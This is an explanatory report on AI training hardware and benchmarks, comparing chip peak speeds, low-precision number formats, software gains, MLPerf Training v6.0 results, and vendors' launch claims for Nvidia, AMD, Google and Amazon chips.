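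The same paper also reports a more controlled test of a different kind of generated data, video. The team trained video models on 88 hours of footage of a remote-controlled robot, then used them to generate 827 hours of new video showing the robot doing other tasks. Another model estimated the movements in each video. When the team added videos of this kind while adapting GR00T N1 to new tasks, using 10 percent of the human demonstrations, the success rate on the real robot rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points over eight tasks. The gain is useful but far from 40 percent. The versions with and without the added videos had both been pre-trained on generated data, so the test measures only the benefit of adding more.

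Generating the 827 hours of video took about 105,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's L40 chips, while pre-training GR00T N1 took about 50,000 GPU-hours on the faster H100. Generated robot data can therefore save human labour while using a great deal of machine time. Nvidia's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* claims that the company developed GR00T N1.5, the next version, in 36 hours instead of nearly three months. The same caution applies here, because the three months are an estimate of how long manual data collection would have taken.

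*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* provides the most direct evidence on mixing simulated and real demonstrations. Nvidia reports that policies trained on a small real dataset and a large simulated one had an average success rate 38 percent higher than policies trained on real data alone. Adding simulated data still helped with 400 real demonstrations, so the benefit was not limited to cases with almost no real examples. As with the 40 percent figure, the size of the gain is unclear without the underlying success rates.

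As with a compute multiplier, the amount of real data that simulation saves depends on how many real demonstrations the baseline would need to match the mixed policy. A gain in success rate doesn't measure this, however precise it is. The saving could be small for tasks that depend on friction or soft materials, which simulators reproduce poorly.

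## What a new chip generation changes

A new generation of AI chips usually improves the arithmetic units, the number formats they accept, the memory, the links to other chips and the power supply together. Each of these limits a different stage of training, so a chip with three times the peak FLOP/s may train one model much faster and another at almost the same speed.

### What each part does

Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is multiplying large matrices. On Nvidia's GPUs, units called Tensor Cores do this a small block at a time, and Google's AI chips, the TPUs, have a similar matrix unit. Faster matrix units help when matrix multiplication takes up most of the running time. Attention also needs many exponentials, which a different unit calculates. According to Nvidia, its Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit matrices 2.5 times as fast as the older Hopper chips but calculate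 exponentials only 1.1 times as fast. Blackwell Ultra, an improved version, roughly doubled the exponential rate, and in Nvidia's benchmark runs this sped up attention by up to 1.3 times.

The H100 is a Hopper chip, the B200 is Blackwell and the B300 is Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia also sells racks that combine 72 Blackwell GPUs with its own CPUs, under the names GB200 and GB300.

Number formats with fewer bits relieve two bottlenecks. The arithmetic units process more numbers per second, and each number uses less memory and takes less time to move.

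Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip fetches data from its main memory. Each second, a GB300 can do 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations but fetch only 8 trillion bytes, so it has to do 625 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices involves about 2,700 operations per byte, because each number is used in thousands of multiplications. Adding the same matrices involves only one operation for every three bytes, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all of that time. More bandwidth would speed up the addition but not the multiplication.

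Memory capacity affects how developers divide a model among chips. If the parameters and intermediate results don't fit in memory, developers must either split the model across more chips, which must exchange data, or discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. In one of Nvidia's fine-tuning benchmarks, a model with 70 billion parameters fitted into a single Blackwell Ultra GPU, so chips didn't need to exchange data. Training needs less memory per unit of arithmetic than running a finished model does. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, has six stacks of memory, while the version for running models has eight.

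Links between chips matter most for mixture-of-experts models, because their subnetworks, called experts, sit on different chips, and each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. In a GB300 rack, Nvidia's NVLink gives each GPU 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 100 over the network between racks.

The training speeds in Nvidia's *Performance Summary* provide a rough test of the links. NVLink connects groups of 8 GPUs in B300 systems and 72 in GB300 systems, and each B300 has 90 percent of the GB300's peak 8-bit speed. On a model small enough to train on 8 GPUs, the GB300 was 1.11 times as fast, which matches the difference in peak speed. On DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model that trained on 256 GPUs, it was 1.79 times as fast. Better links probably explain most of the extra speedup, though Nvidia also divided the model differently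 on the two systems.

Power limits the speed a chip can sustain. The GB300 can draw 1,400 watts and the GB200 1,200. Nvidia lists the same peak 8-bit speed for both, but the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B 1.24 times as fast in 8-bit, which Nvidia attributes to its larger memory and higher power limit. If both chips ran at their limits, speed per watt rose by only about 7 percent. The gain over the H100 was much larger, with 3.2 times the speed for twice the power.

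Power also limits how many chips a site can run. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the site's other power use.

### Peak speeds at equal precision

Chip makers quote both dense and sparse peaks. A sparse peak assumes that some numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't produce such patterns, so the table uses dense peaks, in trillions of FLOP/s. A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that there is no figure to compare.

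| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | – | – | 40 or 80 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 2,000 | – | 80 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 270 | 1,100 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 1,800–2,300 |
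| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 | About 1,000 |
| Google TPU 8t | – | – | 12,600 | 216 | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 144 | – |

The speeds for the B200, B300 and Rubin come from Nvidia's specifications, which are still preliminary for Rubin. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists Ironwood's peak speeds, and AWS lists Trainium3's. The TPU 8t's peak speeds come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

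The power column is less reliable. The B200 and B300 figures come from Verda, a cloud company. XPU.pub inferred the Ironwood figure from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts. Rubin's power range comes from AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weak source. If the range is right, Rubin does no more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the B200.

Recent generations have improved low-precision arithmetic much more than 16-bit arithmetic. The B300 has the same 16-bit and 8-bit peak speeds as the B200 and improves mainly on 4-bit speed and memory. Trainium3 doubled the 8-bit peak speed of Trainium2 but left the 16-bit peak almost unchanged. Trainium3's 4-bit format is no faster than its 8-bit format, but it reduces the amount of data to store and move.

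### Mismatched peaks

Depending on which peaks a vendor chooses, Rubin can appear to be anything from 1.8 to 22 times as fast as the B200.

| Rubin peak | B200 peak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense | 16-bit dense | 1.8 |
| 8-bit dense | 8-bit dense | 3.9 |
| 4-bit dense | 4-bit dense | 3.9 |
| 4-bit sparse | 4-bit dense | 5.6 |
| 4-bit dense | 8-bit dense | 7.8 |
| 4-bit sparse | 16-bit dense | 22 |

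For a developer who trains in 16-bit, the relevant ratio is 1.8. A developer who moves from 8-bit on the B200 to 4-bit on Rubin could use more of the extra speed, but part of the 7.8 ratio would come from switching to 4-bit, which the B200 already supports.

Published comparisons sometimes mix dense and sparse peaks. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 8-bit peaks of 4,500 trillion FLOP/s for the B200 and 10,000 trillion for the B300. The B200 figure is dense and the B300 figure appears to be sparse, so the B300 looks 2.2 times as fast even though its dense 8-bit peak is the same or only slightly higher.

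In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's Amin Vahdat advertises nearly three times the computing performance per pod, the largest group of directly linked chips. The TPU 8t pod reaches 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 4-bit precision, 2.8 times the 42.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that an Ironwood pod reaches in 8-bit. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the 4-bit format doubles the throughput of the TPU 8t's matrix unit. At equal precision, a TPU 8t pod would then be only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood pod.

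The number of chips can also differ between the systems being compared. Amazon's claim of 4.4 times the computing performance, in *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), compares a server of 144 chips with one of 64. Each new chip is 1.9 times as fast as the old one in 8-bit arithmetic and no faster in 16-bit.

Even when chips' peak speeds are compared at the same precision, the ratio is only a rough guide to training speed. Rubin's 8-bit peak is 3.5 times the GB300's, but chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, guesses that Rubin will run most existing programs only 1.5 to 2 times as fast, depending on whether arithmetic or communication limits them.

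### From peak to achieved speed

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. When Nvidia trained it in 8-bit precision on 256 GB300s, each GPU processed 6,338 tokens per second. At that rate, 1 trillion tokens would take about 43,800 GPU-hours, or about a week on the 256 GPUs.

Nvidia reports the speed as 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. The 6ND rule gives a lower figure:

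6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 6,338 ≈ 1.407 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1,407 trillion.

The two figures describe the same run and differ only in what they count. Dividing each by 6,338 gives the operations per token.

| Part of the count | Operations per token (billions) |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 |
| Attention and smaller corrections | 28 |
| Multi-token prediction | 10 |
| Nvidia's total | 260 |

Multi-token prediction adds a module that learns to predict the token after the next one. An earlier edition of Nvidia's *Performance Summary* lists DeepSeek-V3 without this module at 1,088 trillion FLOP/s and 4,357 tokens per second, which works out to 250 billion operations per token. The module therefore accounts for about 10 billion operations per token.

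Most of the other 28 billion operations are probably attention, which the 6ND rule leaves out. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, each token attends to about 2,048 others on average, which takes roughly 31 billion operations over the forward and backward passes. The rule also overcounts slightly, because it counts looking up a token's input vector as a multiplication.

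The GB300's dense 8-bit peak is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, so

MFU = 1,648 ÷ 5,000 = 33 percent.

The 6ND count gives an MFU of 28 percent. Nvidia's figure would give 16 percent if divided by the sparse 8-bit peak and 66 percent if divided by the 16-bit peak.

The type of model affects how much of its peak throughput a chip achieves. On the same chip in 8-bit precision, Nvidia reached 2,646 trillion FLOP/s with Llama 3.1 405B, an MFU of 53 percent. This model uses all its parameters for every token, so its matrix multiplications are larger than those in a mixture-of-experts model, and the chips don't have to send tokens to experts on other chips.

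A real training run would probably be slower than these tests. Nvidia explains in notes to earlier editions that its tests force tokens to spread evenly among the experts. In practice, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the rest must wait for the busiest ones. A long run also loses time to failures and restarts.

### Fewer bits, slightly faster training

Halving the bits per number seldom halves the training time. The table compares measured speeds on the GB300 from several editions of Nvidia's results, including one from April 2026. Where Nvidia tested two 8-bit recipes, the table uses the faster one as the baseline.

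| Model | Change of format | Gain in peak | Gain in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8-bit to 4-bit | 3× | 1.41× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8-bit to 4-bit | 3× | 1.35× |
| DeepSeek-V3, without multi-token prediction | 16-bit to 8-bit | 2× | 1.13× |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 8-bit to 4-bit | 3× | 1.03× |

Only some of the work speeds up, because developers usually keep attention, normalization and the stored parameters in formats with more bits. Converting between formats also takes time. The two Llama models gain most because large matrix multiplications take up more of their training time. DeepSeek-V3 and Nemotron 3 Super are mixture-of-experts models, which spend more time on communication.

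### What fewer bits do to learning

Low-precision numbers can also make a model learn less from each token. A number in the 4-bit format that Blackwell chips use can have only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor to cover the range of values in a network.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.12. Dividing it by a scale factor of 0.02 gives 6, which the format can store exactly. A value of 0.048 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and scales back to 0.040, an error of 17 percent. A value of 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. For values within each format's normal range, the largest rounding error is about 20 percent in this 4-bit format, 6 percent in the most precise common 8-bit format and 0.4 percent in BF16.

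Random errors of this size partly cancel out over a long run, but consistent ones don't. If small adjustments to the parameters always round to zero, the model never learns from them. A single very large number causes a similar problem, because the scale factor needed to fit it shrinks the other numbers in its block towards zero.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) combines four remedies:

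- Stochastic rounding turns 2.4 into 2 with a probability of 60 percent and into 3 with a probability of 40 percent, so the average is right. The recipe applies this to the gradients, the quantities that determine how each parameter changes.
- A mathematical transform spreads very large values over their neighbours before rounding.
- Square blocks of parameters share a scale factor, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values. Otherwise the backward pass would calculate corrections for a slightly different model.
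- The most sensitive layers, about 16 percent of the total, stay in BF16. When Nvidia put every such layer in 4-bit, training diverged, meaning that the loss stopped improving and rose out of control.

Nvidia tested the 4-bit recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and trained the same model in 8-bit for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model scored 62.62 percent.

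| Group of benchmarks | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| General | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

The 4-bit model is ahead in three groups and behind in two, which suggests that noise explains much of the variation. Nvidia suspects noise in the code result too, because one of the two coding scores dropped at the last measurement.

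The drop in quality is clearer in the loss. For most of the run, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher, but the gap grew to slightly over 1.5 percent as the learning rate fell. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the low estimate from Qiu and colleagues, making up a 1.5 percent gap would take about 35 percent more compute, which would cancel essentially all of the 1.35-fold speedup on Llama 3.1 405B. The extra compute needed is probably smaller, since the exponent may be higher and the benchmark scores barely changed. Nvidia also found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training closed much of the gap.

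The study's baseline was already in 8-bit, so the study doesn't measure what a developer loses by moving down from 16-bit. It also comes from the company that designed the format and sells the chips.

A second long run supports the claim that 4-bit training can stay stable. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes pre-training in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens, then switching to BF16, with training planned to end at 6 trillion. Unlike Nvidia's recipe, the run didn't exempt the first and last layers from 4-bit. It still relied on Nvidia's software, recipe and training data, so it isn't a fully independent test of the format.

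*Dory1.0-4B* reports that training in 4-bit was about 20 percent faster than in BF16, although Blackwell chips have a peak throughput four to six times as high in 4-bit as in BF16. By Amdahl's law, a gain this small would follow if the multiplications moved to 4-bit had taken only about a fifth of the original training time. The 20 percent figure measures only speed, not how much the model learned from each token.

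### Faster training on the same chip

Better software can speed up training as much as a new chip. In three months, Nvidia raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 1.27, with no change to the hardware. It gives separate figures for several of the improvements:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Taking the CPU out of the training loop and merging small operations | Over 8% |
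| Sending tokens between experts while other arithmetic continues | 8% |
| Choosing and sorting tokens for the experts more efficiently | 5% |
| Dividing the layers more evenly among groups of GPUs | 4% |

These multiply to about 1.27. Nvidia also moved attention from 16-bit to 8-bit, which brought a further speedup it doesn't quantify, so some of the gains probably overlap. It reports that the change didn't affect model quality. A later release of the software ran at 1,640 trillion FLOP/s, so the improvement lasted.

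The older GB200 also improved, but only by a factor of 1.19 between the April and June editions of the results. Some of the new methods need extra memory, which the GB300 has.

Software gains can look like hardware gains. In an article about the record, Nvidia compares the GB300's 1,648 trillion FLOP/s with an earlier 606 on the GB200 and calls this roughly three times the throughput "in a single generation". With the June software, however, the GB200 reached 1,292, or 2.1 times its earlier speed. The GB300 was 1.28 times as fast as that.

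Programs that start out badly tuned can improve even more. Nvidia reports that six months of work on JAX, a software framework from Google, made DeepSeek-V3 train nearly ten times as fast on the same hardware. The JAX version still reached only 1,025 trillion FLOP/s, well below the speed of Nvidia's own software.

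## The MLPerf Training benchmark

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality, under the same rules for every entrant. By contrast, a chip's throughput doesn't show how much a model learns from each token, and vendors choose the model and settings in their own speed tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has run the MLPerf benchmarks since 2018. For version 6.0, published in June 2026, MLCommons (2026) lists 24 organizations and 95 different systems. The entrants, not an outside laboratory, run the tests on their own machines, and competitors check the submitted results.

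### Why the clock runs to a quality target

A change that raises throughput can also slow learning. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an early image-classification test. The model reached the target accuracy after about 64 passes through the data with batches of about 4,000 images, but could need more than 80 with batches of about 16,000. Larger batches let more chips work at once, so the run may still finish sooner, but a throughput test would count the extra computation as useful work.

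The same thing happens with language models. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who design new tests, lists the average number of training examples that reference runs needed:

| Test | Small batch | Examples needed | Large batch | Examples needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,152 | 313,000 | 4,608 | 488,000 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 162,000 | 128 | 346,000 | 2.1× |
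| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 8 | 3,190 | 128 | 11,290 | 3.5× |

The guide recommends setting the target just after the steepest part of the learning curve. Further along, the curve is so flat that a tiny difference in quality would greatly change the training time. The test also has to limit the compute it needs, so a reference run should normally take about a week on one GPU, although the largest models need far more.

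### Repeated runs, divisions and review

Because random choices affect how long a run takes, entrants repeat each test, discard the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. Most tests require ten runs, so the result is an average of eight. Llama 3.1 405B requires only three because each run is expensive, and its result is the middle one. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* puts the remaining variation at very roughly ±5 percent, or ±2.5 percent for image tests. At ±5 percent, two equally fast systems could appear to differ by up to about 10 percent. If a submission reaches the target with less data than the reference runs needed at the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its time to match the expected amount of data.

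In the closed division, entrants must train the reference model and may tune only the hyperparameters on a published list. They can rewrite the software and use lower-precision number formats. The open division also allows other models and training methods.

One set of open-division results shows why the closed division needs its restrictions. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by entrants, HPE describes training Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack. HPE cut the training time from 475 minutes to 158 by shortening the warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, and then to 50 minutes by also using smaller batches. These hyperparameter changes alone made training 9.5 times as fast on the same chips, a larger gain than any recent chip generation has brought.

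Under a 2024 version of MLCommons' submission rules, each entrant then reviews the code of at least one other and files an objection for any violation it finds. If discussion doesn't settle an objection, the entrants vote. Each organization has one vote, which it can use even on objections to its own entry. Entrants may correct their code or withdraw results until shortly before publication. MLCommons releases the code along with the results, so outsiders can try to reproduce them.

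### A two-minute run of DeepSeek-V3

Version 6.0 added a test based on the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3. Its designers started from DeepSeek's published parameters instead of having entrants train the model from scratch. MLCommons explains that such models send tokens very unevenly to their experts early in training, and that this phase took up about half of the short test when training began from scratch. The test uses Llama 3's tokenizer instead of DeepSeek's, which made the distribution uneven again. After 50 extra training steps corrected this, the experts stayed evenly loaded for more than 98 percent of the test.

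Each batch must contain at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens per update. The model also trains efficiently with batches of 512 to 2,000 sequences, but the designers set the higher minimum because DeepSeek's batches grew to that size, and because very small batches could produce short training times that don't apply to production training.

The run ends when the loss on held-out text falls to 3.6. At that loss, the model's typical probability for the right token is e^−3.6, or 2.7 percent. This is poor for a finished model, probably because the new tokenizer undid part of what the model had learned. The test therefore measures how fast a system can repair a trained model. The repair uses the same operations as ordinary pre-training but doesn't produce a better model than DeepSeek's.

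The fastest run took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s, or about 276 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours for training the original model, about 10,000 times as many. The two figures aren't equivalent because DeepSeek used H800s, an older Nvidia chip. But even if one GB300 did the work of five H800s, the run would equal only about one two-thousandth of the original training.

The table compares results by system size, using times from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026).

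| GPUs | GB200 (minutes) | GB300 (minutes) | GB300 speedup | GB300 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.4 | 33.4 | 1.48× | 143 |
| 512 | 27.6 | 17.5 | 1.58× | 149 |
| 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | 1.42× | 189 |
| 4,096 | 4.38 | 3.09 | 1.42× | 211 |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | 1.65× | 276 |

With 32 times as many GB300s, the test ran 16.5 times as fast, so it used almost twice as many GPU-hours. At 8,192 chips, the minimum batch has fewer than two sequences per chip, so communication takes up more of the time. CoreWeave, the cloud company behind the three largest GB300 runs, ran the test 2.7 times as fast on 8,192 chips as on 2,048. That is 68 percent of the ideal fourfold gain, though CoreWeave describes its scaling as near-linear.

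The smallest run in the table would have processed about 3 billion tokens in roughly 50 updates, at the speed Nvidia has reported for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. That is enough to measure steady training speed, but too little to show whether a number format stays accurate over trillions of tokens. In Nvidia's 4-bit experiment, the gap in loss widened late in training. Such a short run also can't show how good the finished model would be, or how much time a run of several weeks would lose to failures.

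The timed period also excludes some preparation. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMD compiles its programs during a warm-up and then resets the model before the measured run begins. Compiling adds little to a run of several weeks, but if it were timed, it could take up most of a two-minute test.

### AMD and Nvidia at equal chip counts

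Nvidia's chips set the fastest time on all seven tests in version 6.0:

| Test | Fastest system | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300s | 2.02 | 276 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200s | 7.07 | 965 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small mixture-of-experts model | 512 GB300s | 7.43 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 GB200s | 4.46 | 76 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 512 GB300s | 0.40 | 3.4 |
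| FLUX.1, an image generator | 512 GB300s | 17.1 | 146 |
| DLRM-DCNv2, a recommendation model | 64 GB300s | 0.67 | 0.7 |

These records don't reliably show how fast a chip is, because they depend heavily on how many chips each company used. Wccftech reports a 13.1-fold difference on Llama 3.1 8B between Nvidia's 4.46 minutes and the nearest alternative's 58.63, but Nvidia's system had 1,024 chips and the other, built with AMD's MI350X, had 16. The AMD system used about 16 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth as many as Nvidia's.

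Dividing by the number of chips doesn't make that comparison fair either. Large clusters need more GPU-hours for the same job, partly because of communication and partly because larger batches need more data. It is better to compare systems of the same size, as in this table of eight-chip results:

| Chip | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning (minutes) | Llama 3.1 8B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 5.6 | 63.5 |
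| Nvidia B200 | 7.9 | 82.2 |
| AMD MI355X | 8.3 | 86.8 |
| AMD MI350X | 10.1 | 109.0 |
| AMD MI325X | – | 238.1 |
| AMD MI300X | 28.6 | – |

Wccftech labels the times in the second row as GB200, but it also uses that label for B200 systems, such as CoreWeave's run on 64 B200s. The eight-chip times are also consistent with AMD (2026), which puts the MI355X within 5 percent of the B200 on the fine-tuning test and within 6 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. AMD says both chips used 4-bit formats. These gaps are close to MLPerf's usual variation, so the two chips are about equally fast on these tests. The MI355X took 47 percent longer than the GB300 on the fine-tuning test and 37 percent longer on Llama 3.1 8B.

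AMD also advertises a 3.5-fold gain over its first MLPerf entry, a year earlier. This figure compares an MI300X using 8-bit numbers with an MI355X using 4-bit numbers and newer software. The MI355X became 19 percent faster on this test in the last seven months of that year, which Arunachalam and colleagues attribute mainly to 4-bit training and better software. Dividing 3.5 by 1.19 leaves a factor of about 2.9, which comes from the newer chip and the software available in the previous round.

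AMD's statement that it matched the scale of Nvidia's largest submission is true only of FLUX.1, where both companies' chips ran in 512-chip systems. On other tests, Nvidia's systems had up to 8,192 chips. Even on FLUX.1, the 512 AMD chips were older MI300Xs and took 74.4 minutes, while Nvidia's 512 GB300s took 17.1.

### Checking the footnotes

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies comparing results to state any difference in benchmark version or chip count, but not in number format. The guidelines also forbid presenting calculated figures, such as speed per chip, as official MLPerf results.

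Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that GB300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 racks "in this round" at the same scale. But the chart footnote in Nvidia's technical article lists eight entries, two of them from version 5.1, published seven months earlier. If those two are GB200 results, better software accounts for part of the GB300's advantage on the tests they cover.

This can't affect DeepSeek-V3, which was new in version 6.0. Wccftech's figures for that test give speedups of 1.42 to 1.65, so 1.6 is near the top of the range and 1.5 is more typical. Some of the difference may come from the entrants, since at 8,192 chips CoreWeave ran the GB300s and Nvidia ran the GB200s. In Nvidia's throughput tests that month, the GB300 was only 1.28 times as fast as the GB200 on this model. Errors of 5 percent in opposite directions for the two chips would raise that to 1.41,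 which is below the 1.48 measured in MLPerf on 256 chips. The MLPerf entries therefore probably differ in tuning as well as hardware. CoreWeave trained in 8-bit, so its results on this test can't be explained by the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia lists among the reasons for the chip's lead.

The other two claims concern Llama 3.1 405B. The table combines their figures, and the times marked "about" come from the companies' published ratios.

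| Version | Chips | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2,560 Hopper | About 56 | About 2,400 |
| 5.0 | 2,496 Blackwell | About 27 | About 1,140 |
| 5.1 | 2,560 Blackwell, in 4-bit | 18.8 | 802 |
| 6.0 | 4,096 GB300 | 9.8 | 667 |

CoreWeave reports that its version 6.0 run was 2.8 times as fast as its version 5.0 run, and says the gain came from software, not from more GPUs. Its post doesn't give the number of chips in the earlier run. The speedup implies that the earlier run took about 27 minutes, which matches the largest Blackwell run in version 5.0. That run used 2,496 chips and was very probably CoreWeave's. If so, the new run used 1.64 times as many chips, and the speedup per chip was about 1.7 times.

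The remaining factor of 1.7 comes partly from software and partly from CoreWeave's move to a newer chip, the GB300. According to Nvidia, 4-bit training and better software raised the speed per Blackwell chip by 42 percent between versions 5.0 and 5.1. That leaves a factor of about 1.2 for the GB300, later software and differences in tuning. The true gain per chip is probably slightly higher than these figures suggest, because larger clusters are less efficient.

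Nvidia's claim that Blackwell was three times as fast as Hopper is based on runs with 2,560 chips of each kind. The Blackwell chips trained in NVFP4, while Hopper chips have no 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia doesn't give the Hopper format, but it was probably 8-bit. The Hopper result also comes from an earlier round. In version 5.0, before anyone had submitted a 4-bit result, Blackwell needed about 1,140 GPU-hours and Hopper about 2,400, a ratio of 2.1. That ratio is a better estimate of what the chip contributed, and is slightly below the 2.5-fold increase in peak 8-bit speed from the H100 to the GB200. The threefold figure is still relevant to developers willing to train in 4-bit.

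### How far to trust the results

The quality target is MLPerf's main advantage over throughput tests. AMD found that Llama 2 70B didn't reach the target when trained only in 4-bit, so it switched to 8-bit for the last part of the run. In version 5.1, Nvidia also finished its 4-bit runs with a few updates in 8-bit. Under a throughput test, both companies would have received full credit for 4-bit speed. MLCommons sets the targets from reference runs in 16-bit or 32-bit, so entrants can't make a low-precision format look good by lowering the target.

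The results also seem to be reproducible. AMD says its partners' times on the two language-model tests were within 6 percent of its own. But everyone involved had access to heavily tuned software, and an ordinary customer's program may run much more slowly. Nvidia reports a 93 percent speedup on GPT-OSS-20B from merging small operations and taking the CPU out of the training loop. AMD gained 28 percent on FLUX.1 by rewriting the routine for one type of operation.

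Systems with closely related chips can differ in training time too. KRAI, a benchmarking company, found that the fine-tuning test took 30 to 35 percent longer on Nvidia's GH200 than on the same number of H200s, although both are Hopper chips. The GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700, and KRAI considers this difference in power the main reason.

Companies choose which tests to enter, so missing results are hard to interpret. *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an analysis by the investor site What The Chip Happened, counts 227 closed-division results, 197 of them on Nvidia chips, and finds AMD chips in only three of the seven tests. Vultr, a cloud company, describes a GPT-OSS-20B result on AMD chips in its statement, but the analysis lists no such result. Vultr may have withdrawn it during the review. Amazon didn't take part, and Google entered DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia hardware. The round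 therefore provides no check on the advertised speeds of Amazon's Trainium3 or Google's newest TPUs.

MLPerf results don't include prices, so a faster result may not mean cheaper training. On 256 chips, the GB300 finished the DeepSeek-V3 test 1.48 times as fast as the GB200. A developer who rents chips by the hour would save money only if the GB300's hourly price were less than 1.48 times the GB200's.

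## Vendors' launch claims and independent tests of chips

Buyers usually see a vendor's launch claim for a chip long before any MLPerf result. The claim is often a projection for one favourable workload. Outside tests also come later, and the testers often depend on the vendor for machines, software or data.

### Hopper and Blackwell

When Nvidia announced its Hopper chips in March 2022, it claimed that the H100 would train models up to 9 times as fast as the A100. The workload in Nvidia's datasheet is a mixture-of-experts model with 395 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. The projected training time on about 8,000 GPUs fell from 7 days to 20 hours, a factor of 8.4.

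At equal precision, the H100's peak speed was only 3.2 times the A100's, according to Nvidia (2022). The H100 could also use 8-bit numbers, which doubled the ratio to 6.4. In the projection, the H100s also used a new Nvidia network, not yet released, that could connect up to 256 GPUs, while the A100s used ordinary InfiniBand.

For GPT-3, which uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, Nvidia first claimed that the H100 trained 6 times as fast as the A100, according to InfoQ (2022). On its current H100 page, Nvidia claims up to 4 times and still labels the figure a projection. Tests by SemiAnalysis, described below, allow a rough check. If an A100 trains GPT-3 at 50 percent MFU, an H100 using 8-bit numbers was about 3.7 times as fast in January 2024 and 5.0 times as fast by December.

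Nvidia projected that the GB200 would train 4 times as fast as the H100, assuming a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic and about 32,800 GPUs of each kind. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), by Nvidia engineers, later reported measurements for DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit. Each GB200 processed 4,020 tokens per second and each H100 processed 1,412, a ratio of 2.8. This result doesn't disprove the launch claim, which was for a much larger model and cluster, where the GB200's faster links could matter more.

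The engineers also report a gain of about 3 times on a second model, Qwen3-235B, but the GB200 used 8-bit numbers in that test and the H100 used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit numbers, the gain was 2.4 times.

### Rubin's first training results

In January 2026, Nvidia claimed that developers would need only a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs to train mixture-of-experts models. TMTPost's *Nvidia Unveils 'Vera Rubin' Platform as Next Generation of AI Computing* (2026) instead gives a 3.5-fold gain in training speed. This figure matches the ratio of Rubin's peak 8-bit speed to the GB300's, so it may come from the chips' specifications rather than a training run.

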